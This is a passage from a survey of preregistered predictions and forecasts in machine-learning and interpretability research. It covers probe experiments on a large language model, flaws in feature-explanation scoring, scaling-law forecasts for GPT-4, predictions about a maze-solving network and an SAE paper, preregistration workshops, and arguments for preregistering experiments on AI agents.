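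Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested a prediction about whether a much larger language model, the open-weight Gemma-4-31B-it with 31 billion parameters, represents the path it rejects when it chooses between two. The model read a description of a branching graph with rewards at the ends and answered A or B. Sion recorded its activations just before the answer and applied a probe, a small model trained to read information from activations. The probe had to pick the state two steps along the rejected path from six candidates. It succeeded only if it was right for both graphs in a pair that differed on the rejected path, so independent guesses would succeed about 2.8% of the time.

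Sion fixed the probe, the pass mark and four baselines that the probe had to beat, generated a separate test set of 4,800 graphs, and evaluated the probe on it once. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of the 293 qualifying pairs, while a baseline that used only simple features of the text and the model's own answer succeeded on 19.5%. The probe beat only one of the four baselines, so the prediction failed. It had succeeded on only 3.0% during development, but Sion kept the criterion and ran the test.

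The failure reveals little about Gemma, because Sion later found that the probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt names outright. Sion had checked beforehand that the model could do the task and that the recorded activations were accurate, but not that the probe could read an easy fact. With an instrument gate like that of Li and Sreedhar, this prediction might have gone unscored rather than failed. In a redesigned experiment, Sion first required an improved probe to identify the first state on the chosen path, which it did with 89% accuracy. The probe then identified the correct continuation of the rejected path 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Sion treats this result as exploratory and did not run a new sealed test, because it would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting so small an effect.

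Sion registered a prediction about the internals of a 31-billion-parameter model, but it has little bearing on the continuity claim because Sion did not derive it from findings in a smaller model. The project started with a 4-billion-parameter model and dropped it, as planned, when it got only 56% of the easiest choices right, below the registered minimum of 70%. Computing cost was not an obstacle, since Sion spent about four dollars on cloud services for the whole project.

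Predictions about features also need a trustworthy measure. In a common method, one language model writes an explanation of what activates an SAE feature, and another uses the explanation to judge whether the marked words in an excerpt activate it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) showed that the test items can reveal the answer without the explanation. In stored excerpts for 500 features of GPT-2 small, the strongest activation nearly always falls on the middle token. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked achieves a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative items) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and when the marks on negative items are placed randomly, the rule's balanced accuracy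 falls to 0.880, which is still higher than the language models'. A researcher who registered "the larger model will have a feature for French, with an explanation score above 0.8" could therefore pass with a worthless explanation.

Chen registered several tests of how much damage this flaw does. One checked whether it changes which features come out as well explained. For 49 features, Chen compared scores on the stored excerpts with scores on natural text that lacks the position clue. Under the plan, Chen would conclude that the flaw did harm if the stored-excerpt scores correlated more strongly with the clue than with the natural-text scores. The rank correlation was 0.51 with the clue and 0.73 with the natural-text scores, so the test did not show harm. In simulated data, the same test reliably detected distortion only when the clue supplied about 70% of the weight, so it could have missed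 a smaller effect.

Another registered test compared how well Jev, a commercial decision model, and GPT-4 could predict the activity of 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL from written explanations. Jev scored higher, with an average correlation of 0.197 against 0.160, but GPT-4 did better at ranking when the rating scale was coarser. Chen's plan had also provided for this unfavourable outcome. These tests evaluate measuring instruments and include no predictions about how GPT-2 computes anything.

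### A standard procedure for claims about mechanisms

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a three-step procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate for any claim about a mechanism in a population of models.

1. Predict. Researchers derive from the mechanism a prediction that could fail, and register it before they generate the test data. They then test it blind on models that they did not use to form the hypothesis.
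2. Intervene. They change the supposed mechanism directly, for instance by editing weights or holding a value fixed, and check whether larger changes have larger effects. They also run controls and report effect sizes and possible confounds.
3. Validate. They test whether the claim still holds outside the conditions in which they developed it, without readjusting any of the method's settings.

Bugaud tried the procedure on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. The claim concerned dimensions of that state that do not respond to the input. Across 300 new networks, the blind prediction had an AUROC of 0.97, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 97% of the time. At the registered cut-off, 97.8% of the cases it flagged were positive, and it found 92.0% of all positive cases. All 393 interventions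 on the mechanism had the expected effect, and the claim held in all 160 trials at 12.5 times the scale.

Thirteen of Bugaud's 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds, which may be the most informative figure. Because Bugaud reports the failures, readers can allow for the chance that the other two passed by luck. The result also suggests that plausible ideas about mechanisms are often wrong, even in networks far simpler than a language model.

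Predict-Intervene-Validate is hard to apply to the largest models because the first step needs many of them. Bugaud could train 300 small networks, but a developer may train only one model at its largest size. Researchers could register many predictions about that one model, such as one for each of 50 attention heads. But the heads share the same training and architecture, so 50 successes would be much weaker evidence than successes in 50 separate models. The second step needs only one model, if researchers have its weights.

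### What the records have in common

The table separates the two parts of *Natural Ungrokking*, because the predictions about public models are the ones that bear on larger sizes.

| Study | Model size | What was predicted | Registration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Natural Ungrokking*, authors' own models | 11.5 million | Behaviour, mainly accuracy and output probabilities | Plan in the authors' version history | 20 passed, 10 failed, 8 unscored |
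| *Natural Ungrokking*, public models | 70 million to 1.4 billion | Behaviour during training | Same | 2 passed, 2 failed |
| Cacioli | 2.9 to 33.5 million | Behaviour | Public registry, after a pilot | 3 passed, one of which restates another; 1 failed |
| *From Plato to Aristotle* | Simplified models and pretrained networks of many sizes | Representations | Preregistered tests | Main predictions passed in the simplified models; trained networks contradicted several |
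| Sion | 31 billion | Representation | Hashed files and a sealed test set | Failed, beating 1 of 4 baselines |
| Chen | 117 million and 1.5 billion | Performance of methods for scoring explanations | Author's own files | Mixed: Jev beat GPT-4 on the main measure; harm to rankings not shown |
| Bugaud | Small recurrent networks | Mechanism | Thresholds fixed before the test | 2 of 15 hypotheses survived |

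Outsiders can check some of these records more easily than others. Cacioli's is the easiest to trust, because a third party holds the registration and the models did not exist when Cacioli filed it. Li and Sreedhar control the repository that holds their plan, but they released the plan with the scoring code. For the main edits, they also wrote a second scoring program from the text of the plan and required the two programs to agree before they read any results. Their own models were new, but anyone could have tested the Pythia models beforehand. Sion describes the seal on the test set as a procedural safeguard that would not keep out an administrator. Chen intends to release the preregistrations on publication, so readers of the preprint cannot yet check them.

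The researchers also set their own criteria for success, and some were easy to meet. Cacioli required only that repetition raise the probability of a noun in significantly more than half of the tests, although it had done so for every pair in a pilot. Sion's requirement to beat four baselines was much harder to meet. None of these studies was a registered report.

Predictions of direction were generally more accurate than predictions of an amount or a boundary. Li and Sreedhar correctly predicted that the collapse would be deeper in smaller models, but not how deep it would be in the smallest one. They also correctly predicted that accuracy would fall as they removed support for "an", but misjudged the dose at which the rule would no longer survive. Cacioli correctly predicted the direction of the repetition effect in every combination, but the more exact prediction about each further repetition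 was wrong. A directional prediction can be right by luck half the time, and people with different theories may agree on it. A numerical prediction is harder to get right by luck, but it requires a theory of how a quantity changes with model size, and only the mathematical work on representations came close to having one.

Most of these works are preprints or workshop papers, and other groups have not yet repeated the experiments. Li and Sreedhar published their failures alongside their successes, and Sion published a study whose main prediction failed. But other researchers may have abandoned privately registered projects after a bad result.

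None of these researchers took a circuit or a feature from a small language model and predicted its counterpart in a larger one. Li and Sreedhar predicted behaviour across model sizes, Sion looked inside a large model without a smaller one to extrapolate from, and Bugaud scaled up a mechanism, but only in recurrent networks.

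## Forecasts of model behaviour and of interpretability results

People have also made many dated forecasts about AI models and the research on them outside registered experiments. Developers forecast what a model will do before they finish training it. Others have tried to predict what researchers will find inside a particular network, or what an interpretability paper will report. These are different targets, because a model can score exactly as forecast while computing its answers in a way nobody expected, and a paper's contents depend on what its authors tried as well as on the model.

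### Forecasting GPT-4 from much smaller models

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes the best-known forecasts of a larger model's behaviour. One concerned the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In earlier models, loss had fallen along a smooth curve as developers used more computing power for training. OpenAI assumed that the curve had the form

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

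where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the amount of computation, $b$ is negative, and $c$ is a floor that no amount of computation removes. Three or more small models are enough to estimate $a$, $b$ and $c$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two tenfold increases in computation lower the loss from 1.628 to 1.499 and then to 1.396. The second gain is about four fifths of the first. If later gains keep shrinking at that rate, two more tenfold increases will bring the loss to about 1.25.

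OpenAI very accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results, from a curve fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

The other forecast was about HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, each with tests that the model's code must pass. OpenAI registered the forecast before GPT-4's training ended, extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% is as large as a rise from 10% to 100%, so even small models that nearly always fail provide a trend to extrapolate. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The main error was in the easiest group,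 where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, models judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, so extrapolating would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

These forecasts are hard for outsiders to check because OpenAI published them together with the results and disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor the amount of computation. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the forecasts do little to show whether the continuity claim or the discontinuity view is right, since the discontinuity view also allows for smooth changes in behaviour. Loss is also an average over many tokens, so a new mechanism that halved the loss on one typical token in a thousand would lower the average by only 0.05%.

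### Public models and unfinished training runs

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models to fit a curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models instead. They found that a few underlying dimensions account for most of the differences between the models' benchmark scores. Within a family of models, values on these dimensions rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, and performance on harder tasks follows an S-shaped curve as those values increase.

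"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones that had been set aside. Several skills that had seemed to emerge suddenly followed the curves. Simple benchmarks also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. But GPT-4 was already public, so this was a test on withheld data, and the researchers could have known roughly what the result should be. They also registered predictions for models that had not yet been released, which is a stricter test.

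In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and asked language models to forecast how they would continue. They gave each forecaster the run's settings, a description, some of the code and the first 20% of the run's curve, and asked for the curve's value at eight later points. They scored the forecasts against the simple rule of repeating the last observed value. A skill of 0 means no better than that rule and 1 means perfect, so a forecaster whose typical error is a third as large as the rule's has a skill of about 0.67.

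On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, compared with 0.62 for a program that saw only the curve. The advantage was larger on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error (0.43 against 0.13). No method could reliably tell in advance which runs would fail. These forecasts were about the rest of a single run rather than a larger model, and the runs had already finished. The results are still relevant to anyone worried about abrupt change, because the forecasters did well when a curve continued smoothly and badly when it was going to break down.

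In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models with code changes that took effect only after the visible part of the run, so the early curves gave no sign of them. Two leading language models, given descriptions of the changes, correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the time was right in 46% of cases. A forecaster needs to know something about the cause of a change to predict it before it affects the curve.

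### Why behaviour is easier to register

Forecasts of model behaviour can be scored by an agreed measure, such as whether the model's code passes a set of tests. There is no agreed way to score a prediction that a larger model will contain "the same" circuit, because researchers can reasonably disagree about what counts as the same.

Benchmarks also take few resources, and anyone who can send a model questions can run one. Examining a model's internals requires its weights, and a search for features may require training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) first. A group can often check 20 forecasts of behaviour in a day, but checking 20 forecasts about circuits could take 20 research projects.

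Finally, behaviour usually changes by degrees, so forecasters can predict an amount and measure how far off they were. A prediction that a model has a given attention head can only be right or wrong. Researchers could instead predict graded internal quantities, such as the share of in-context learning lost when they ablate the induction heads. But they have no well-tested curves for how such quantities change with model size, so they would have to guess the shape of the curve as well as the values.

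### Predictions about a maze-solving network

In early 2023, Alex Turner and a small team made predictions about the inside of a network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes containing cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters in 15 layers. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. When it is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Turner's team wanted to know what determines the choice, and they were guided by shard theory, which holds that training gives a network several drives that are activated by different situations, rather than one overall goal.

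Team members recorded their own predictions as they worked, to guard against hindsight bias. Before releasing the results, Turner posted a long list of questions for the public in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and promised to share the findings whether or not they confirmed his hunches. The table compares several questions with what the team reported soon afterwards in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) and in a paper of the same name by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023). In the table, a channel is a grid of activations laid out over the image of the maze.

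| Question | What the team found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network hold some influence on the mouse's route in an obvious form, so that changing it changes where the mouse goes? | Positive values in channel 55 mark the cheese, and placing one elsewhere often redirects the mouse | Yes |
| Does the network have one goal, several that depend on context, or something stranger? | Several context-dependent goals | The second, in the team's own judgement |
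| Does it combine at least two policies, one for the cheese and one for the top-right corner? | The team expected this, but came to think that the goals are richer than these two | Arguable |
| Does it have a "substantial number" of easily interpreted channels after its first block? | Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer visibly track the cheese | Depends on "substantial" |
| Can editing activations make the mouse reach the cheese 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often, without much reducing its trips to the corner? | Subtracting a "cheese vector" makes the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time | Right direction, but the team measured the effect by the mouse's choice at the fork |
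| Can hand-editing at most 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of activations send the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes? | Editing one activation often works, most reliably towards the upper right | No clean verdict |

The last question, on whether editing a small share of activations could control where the mouse goes, shows how a good result can still leave a forecast unscored. The edit changed one of the 32,768 activations in a layer, or about 0.003%, well under the smallest limit in the question. But it did not work everywhere, and according to a post announcing the paper, the mouse is harder to send to squares farther from its usual path to the corner. Among the first people to answer in public, one put the chance that such control was impossible at 75% and another at 7%, and the experiment did not clearly favour either.

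Vague wording made other answers hard to score. One person answered the question about an obvious influence with either 99% or 15%, depending on what the question meant. Another replaced "substantial number" with a specific threshold, giving an 80% chance that there were at least five such channels. The network has at least eleven, so that forecast can count as a success.

The team had also predicted that straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the mouse's choice, even after accounting for path length. A planner that only tries to reach its reward as soon as possible would ignore straight-line distance, so the prediction distinguished shard theory from a common alternative. Testing it was the only behavioural experiment Turner had proposed before the project began. A statistical model fitted to 8,000 mazes showed the effect with the predicted sign. Using straight-line distance and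 three other distances, the team correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that it would.

This success may have come from a flaw in the analysis, which can happen even when a prediction is made in advance. The two distances are closely correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. When the team did a fuller analysis on 10,000 new runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. They now regard the evidence for its influence as weak. Another distance had shown an effect opposite to the one they expected, and they concluded that it was a statistical artefact.

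Turner had a hunch that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse, but he tried it before writing down a probability, so the most striking result had no recorded prediction. He did keep dated forecasts of whether similar edits would work on other models. For language models, he gave 60% early in the project, 35% on 4 March 2023 and 65% on 9 March. For agents that play Atari games, he went from 50% to 30% to 80%. The dates matter because someone who kept only the final number could look more far-sighted than they were. Forecasters who update this often also need to say beforehand which forecast should be scored.

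Apart from these side forecasts about an editing method, the predictions concerned a single small network. They are evidence about how well researchers can anticipate what they will find inside that network, but not inside a larger one.

### Ten forecasts about one paper

In May 2024, Anthropic published a paper on features it had extracted with SAEs from Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized commercial model. It had previously done the same with a one-layer transformer. On 5 May, about two weeks before the paper appeared, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper posted ten things it might contain, with a probability for each. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) reproduces the list in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*.

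Casper judged in *EIS XIII* (2024) that the first three had happened and the other seven had not. The person who wrote Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* scored them the same way. The last column of the table gives the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
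|---|---|---|---|
| People inspect the inputs that activate features and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down and watch the output | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats standard low-cost methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Using the SAE to remove abilities that its training data did not exercise | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
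| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Detecting unusual inputs without having trained on examples of them | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Training the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Making arbitrary edits chosen without first looking at the features | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

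The Brier score is the average of these squared errors:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to item $i$, $o_i$ is its outcome and $n$ is the number of items. Lower scores are better. The ten squared errors add up to 0.2226, so Casper's score is 0.2226 / 10, or about 0.022. Someone who gave every item 50% would have scored 0.25. Someone who knew only that three of the ten would happen, and so gave every item 30%, would have scored 0.21.

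The questions were fairly easy, which makes Casper's score of 0.022 less impressive than it looks. He said he expected the first three items because earlier interpretability papers had done similar things. A forecaster who assumed that the next paper would do what previous papers did and nothing more could have given 90% to the first three items and 10% to the others. Those forecasts would have scored 0.010, which is better than Casper's score. Forecasts of 80% and 20% would have scored 0.040, which is worse. Casper's record suggests that he knew the field well, but it includes no surprising correct prediction.

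The score also depends on how one reads the sixth item. In the original list, Casper said that a fix for a harmful behaviour would have to compete with other methods "in order to be useful". When he scored the paper, he treated competitiveness as part of the forecast. Anthropic had found features for scam emails and deception and had changed the model's behaviour by adjusting features, so a lenient judge might have counted the item as achieved. The item's squared error would then be 0.5625 and the overall Brier score 0.072.

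Casper used a different formula to score the paper. It gained $1-p$ points for each thing it did and lost $p$ points for each thing it did not do. The three things it did added 0.26 and the seven it did not do subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, and he worried that Anthropic's interpretability work might be serving the company's public image more than safety. But the total equals the number of things the paper did (3) minus the number his probabilities implied (3.74). If the ten items were independent, the typical deviation from the expected number would be about 1, so a shortfall of 0.74 is not unusual.

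Mowshowitz thought Casper was holding the paper to an unreasonable standard. Casper wanted to know whether SAEs beat other tools in practice, while Anthropic wanted to know whether the method worked on a large model at all. Mowshowitz reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also saw some miscommunication. Nanda thought the point was to understand SAEs and show that they scale, and that many critics were reacting to popular excitement about steering, which was not new.

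This dispute shows why we can learn little about models from forecasts about papers. Anthropic may never have tried to detect unusual inputs with its SAE. If so, the eighth item failed because of research priorities, and Claude's internals could have been the same had it succeeded. The follow-up question on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, avoided part of this problem by covering public work by anyone on models about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It asked whether at least eight of the ten things would happen within a year. It resolved to "no", but its author had presumed that this had not happened and invited objections rather than searching the literature.

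Casper made a second set of forecasts later in 2024, about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This time every item required SAEs to be competitive with other methods. He gave a 60% probability to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data, and between 10% and 20% to each of seven other items, including new attacks on a model and anomaly detection.

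A researcher at Google DeepMind objected to forecasting "the next paper", because its contents depend on how a team divides up its work. He said that if his team got a good result on any one of the eight achievements, it would probably publish a paper about that alone, so the probabilities should add up to well under 100%. Casper's added up to 165%. The researcher recommended forecasting what would happen by a given date instead. Casper replied that he did expect 1.65 achievements from the next paper, but he agreed that the point was good and said he would not complain much about a paper that did a single thing very well.

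### A market on unfamiliar mechanisms

Eliezer Yudkowsky opened a Manifold market that resolves to "yes" if, by the end of 2026, anyone finds inside a language model a useful pattern that AI researchers and cognitive scientists would not have recognised in 2006. He chose 2006 as an arbitrary date before the rise of deep learning.

Yudkowsky's examples exclude a good deal of interpretability research. In one study, researchers found where a language model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and edited it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. This does not count, because early AI researchers could already represent such facts in their programs. Finding map coordinates inside a model would not count either, nor would finding an old algorithm such as k-nearest neighbours, which classifies an item by the most similar known examples. By the same standard, the Fourier method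 that the small transformer uses for modular addition would presumably not count.

The market is meant to cover whatever lets language models do things that AI could not do in 2006, such as inventing new jokes or holding a realistic conversation. A clarification from January 2025 gives "being able to talk like a person" as an example. Researchers would have to decode part of the thinking behind such an ability in terms a person can understand, not just find the weights involved.

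Yudkowsky states openly in the criteria that he will decide the outcome by his own judgement. In a bet between named opponents, both sides would have to accept the terms, but here traders must forecast both what researchers will discover and whether Yudkowsky will find it unfamiliar enough. A copy of the page from 9 May 2026 shows a price of 26%, which could reflect different beliefs. Traders might think that a serious candidate has a 40% chance of turning up and that Yudkowsky has a 65% chance of accepting it, or that a candidate is almost certain to turn up but he will probably reject it.

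Yudkowsky's criteria also set no minimum size for the model. An unfamiliar pattern in a small language model would be enough for a "yes", even if nobody had predicted it or could find it in a larger model.

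## Trials of preregistration in machine learning

Forecasts and single preregistered experiments depend on researchers volunteering to write down their predictions first. Between 2019 and 2021, a group around João Henriques, Samuel Albanie and Luca Bertinetto went further by asking reviewers to accept or reject machine-learning papers before anyone had run the experiments. Other researchers have debated preregistration for language research, watched students try it, and proposed it for experiments on AI agents. Hardly any of this work examines model internals, but interpretability researchers who want to preregister face many of the same difficulties.

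### Three workshops

In their call for papers, *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?*, the organisers, Henriques, Albanie and colleagues (2019), argued that reviewers are tempted to reward small gains in benchmark scores, so good ideas that don't work go unpublished and other groups waste time finding out the same thing. Under the new scheme, which most fields would call registered reports, reviewers would judge only whether the planned experiments could prove or disprove the hypothesis.

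The first trial was a workshop at a computer-vision conference in 2019. Proposals were due by 20 July, and authors then had eleven weeks, from 10 August to 26 October, to run the experiments. The Computer Vision Foundation, which publishes the conference's papers, lists five from the workshop in *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019).

A larger pilot followed in December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *The pre-registration experiment*, told authors to argue from theory or published evidence, since they would have no results to show. The volume of finished papers, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contains 23. Seven of the eight contributed talks in the workshop's programme have a matching paper in the volume, which gives a rough idea of how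 many authors dropped out. The organisers presumably gave talks to the more promising proposals, so the dropout rate may have been higher among the rest.

Albanie, Henriques and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, set out the procedure for the second NeurIPS workshop.

1. By 19 September 2021, authors submitted a proposal of up to five pages with a hypothesis and an experimental protocol, but no confirmatory results.
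2. Reviewers had a week to assess it, and authors then had a week to respond. The organisers announced their decisions on 22 October.
3. Authors presented the accepted proposals at the workshop on 13 December.
4. They had until 7 May 2022 to submit a full paper with results.
5. A second review checked whether they had made a good-faith attempt to complete the experiments, whatever the outcome.

The organisers accepted ten proposals, fewer than half the number of papers from the 2020 workshop. Four of the ten had an author who had also contributed to the 2020 volume. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues had reported strong interest and several requests to repeat the event, but these numbers suggest that much of the interest came from people who had already taken part. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists no later edition on its page *NIPS Workshop on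 Pre-registration in Machine Learning*.

Judging by their titles, none of the 23 papers from 2020 tested a claim about a mechanism inside a network. The closest was a study of sparsely populated regions in the internal space of one kind of language model. One of the ten proposals from 2021, by Palacio and colleagues, concerned interpretability in a broad sense. It proposed a way to evaluate feature-importance methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Most of the other titles describe a new method or a comparison of methods, and it is fairly easy to register a hypothesis that a method will improve a score.

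*The Case Against Registered Reports* (Gundersen, 2021) found that none of the top twenty AI journals supported registered reports.

### The debate in language research

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, made the case for preregistration in natural language processing (NLP). They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and found only four papers that mentioned preregistration. Two of the four reported a preregistered study of their own.

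Van Miltenburg and colleagues drew up preregistration questions for different kinds of papers. Before an experiment, researchers should state their hypotheses, what they will vary, how they will measure the outcome, which data and settings they will use, and how they will analyse the results. Before an error analysis, in which people read a model's outputs to see what went wrong, they should state which errors they expect, how they will sample the outputs and how many judges will read them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues argue that researchers always begin an error analysis with some expectation, and that writing it down makes surprises easier to recognise. The same applies to researchers who look for a known circuit in a larger model.

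One objection to preregistration is that many good hypotheses come from looking at the data. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken have said they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept this but recommend following up such a discovery with a registered replication on new data. They also concede that much of NLP consists of effects nobody can yet explain, so one could reasonably argue that researchers should develop theories first.

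Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) answered with seven objections in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*. They present the objections as a dialogue between Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. One topic they discuss is p-hacking, which means adjusting the data or analysis until a result looks statistically significant.

| Objection | Socart's argument | Zeny's reply |
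|---|---|---|
| Researchers can borrow a hypothesis afterwards | Someone with an unexpected result can find an earlier paper that suggested it and present the work as a test of that idea | Such work may well need registration; authors who consider it exploratory should also mention hypotheses that would explain different results |
| Preregistration favours confirmatory work | If registered papers seem more trustworthy, supervisors will steer students away from exploration | Exploratory work needs no registration, and a shift towards confirmation would be welcome |
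| Researchers need room to change their minds | A researcher whose hypothesis fails does less harm by adopting one that fits than by hunting for datasets that favour the original | Let her reclassify the work as exploratory |
| Publication bias may get worse | Researchers can explore the data and register only what will succeed, or choose safe hypotheses | They should register before collecting data, and reviewers who have not seen the results cannot penalise negative ones |
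| Researchers may rush to claim ideas | A plan takes less work than a study, so people can claim an idea sooner and discourage others | Let several groups register and pursue the same idea |
| P-hacking may increase | People who have publicly backed a hypothesis will defend it, and switching to a negative finding means more experiments and more forms | Keep the forms short |
| Researchers may become too cautious | Measures that prevent false findings also prevent some true ones, and mistakes in NLP usually do little harm | Exploration still has a place wherever people can tolerate the risk |

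The reply about p-hacking is the weakest because shorter forms don't reduce people's attachment to a hypothesis they have publicly backed. A better reply would be that a detailed registration leaves them fewer ways to defend that hypothesis if the results contradict it.

Socart also argues that negative results take more work to establish. A researcher can show that a technique helps by finding one setting where it does, but she must rule out every implementation and dataset to show that it never helps. Zeny agrees that preregistration does not change this. But preregistration can narrow the question. A prediction about one measure in one named model can fail even if no one has shown that the model lacks the mechanism under every possible definition.

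The objection about exploring data first is more serious for existing models. Socart points out that if registration must come before data collection, each dataset allows only one registered study, and few NLP papers introduce new data. Zeny welcomes the pressure to build new test sets. Interpretability researchers can easily write new prompts, but a new large model is harder to obtain, and someone who has already explored an open-weight model may know roughly what results new prompts will give.

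Søgaard and colleagues conclude that reviewers should require preregistration only for confirmatory work in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, such as legal or medical decision support. They think other research can do without it because experiments are cheap and open, so other researchers soon correct mistakes. They acknowledge that this may not hold for training very large language models, which few groups can repeat, and suggest that such work should perhaps require registration. Studies of those models' internals are also hard to repeat when only the developer has the weights.

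### Watching six students preregister

Søgaard and colleagues argued mostly from hypothetical cases. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues observed six doctoral students in machine learning as they preregistered an analysis.

Preregistration was meant to prevent researchers from choosing the question after seeing which version gives the best answer. A study of reposts on social media illustrates the problem. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. The first task is easy because few posts reach ten reposts, so even a model that always answers "no" would nearly always be right. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result and leave out the second.

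The procedure requires researchers to complete two forms. Before training a model, they state the question, the outcome, the inputs, the data and the measure of success in the first form. Once the model is final, but before they open the test data, they describe the model and any departures from the first form in the second. Interpretability researchers could similarly register the question and measure before studying a small model, then the exact prediction before studying a larger one.

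Each student had a 90-minute session to build a model that predicts depression in teenagers from survey data, followed by an interview. The data had 12 possible outcomes and 24 inputs. Hofman and colleagues shuffled the outcomes in the version that students saw beforehand, so students could examine each variable but not how the outcomes related to the inputs.

Several students listed options instead of making decisions, and the interviewers had to remind them to choose. One student later decided there was a better way to fill in missing answers but kept to the registered one. The interviewers asked what the students would do if the model did worse than expected on the test data. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described further rounds of adjustment using the test data, which would make the final score too optimistic unless they reported what they had done.

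Five of the six students saw benefits, and four said the forms would discourage people from choosing outcomes or measures after seeing results. All six also named obstacles, including the extra time, limits on creativity, the difficulty of picking the best measure in advance, and the lack of a way to verify that researchers had followed their plan. One student worried that the forms would have ruled out an earlier analysis that had led to insights about transformers, but then realised that the analysis had been exploratory and would not have needed them.

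The study had six students from one university and no comparison group, so it can show only that researchers are able to use the forms. Interviewers were also there to catch vague answers, and someone filling in an online form would not have that help. Hofman and colleagues still prefer simple registration to registered reports, the workshops' format, because organisers of registered reports have to find qualified reviewers, whereas a registry only has to date a document. They expect the greatest benefit where new data are hard to obtain. This is true of the largest language models because there are few of them.

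### Experiments on AI agents

Many researchers now run behavioural experiments on language models, using economic games, moral dilemmas or tasks from psychology. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that such experiments need preregistration even more than experiments on people do. Trying another version of a human experiment means recruiting and paying more participants, but a researcher studying a language model can change the prompt and rerun the test within seconds for a few cents, without readers of the paper knowing.

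Vaccaro demonstrated the problem using anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull later estimates towards it. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions. Vaccaro scored each version on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore pick versions that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring.

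The range probably exaggerates how much a researcher could skew the result of a typical study, because each version used a single question. Averaging over all five questions would reduce the variation, but the researcher would still have to choose among models, prompts and presentations.

According to Vaccaro, a registration should fix:

- the exact version of each model, with the date of access for commercial models or the file's hash for open-weight ones;
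- the full text of every prompt, together with the randomness settings, the limits on length and the rules for retrying;
- the main outcome, the statistical test, and the result that would count as support;
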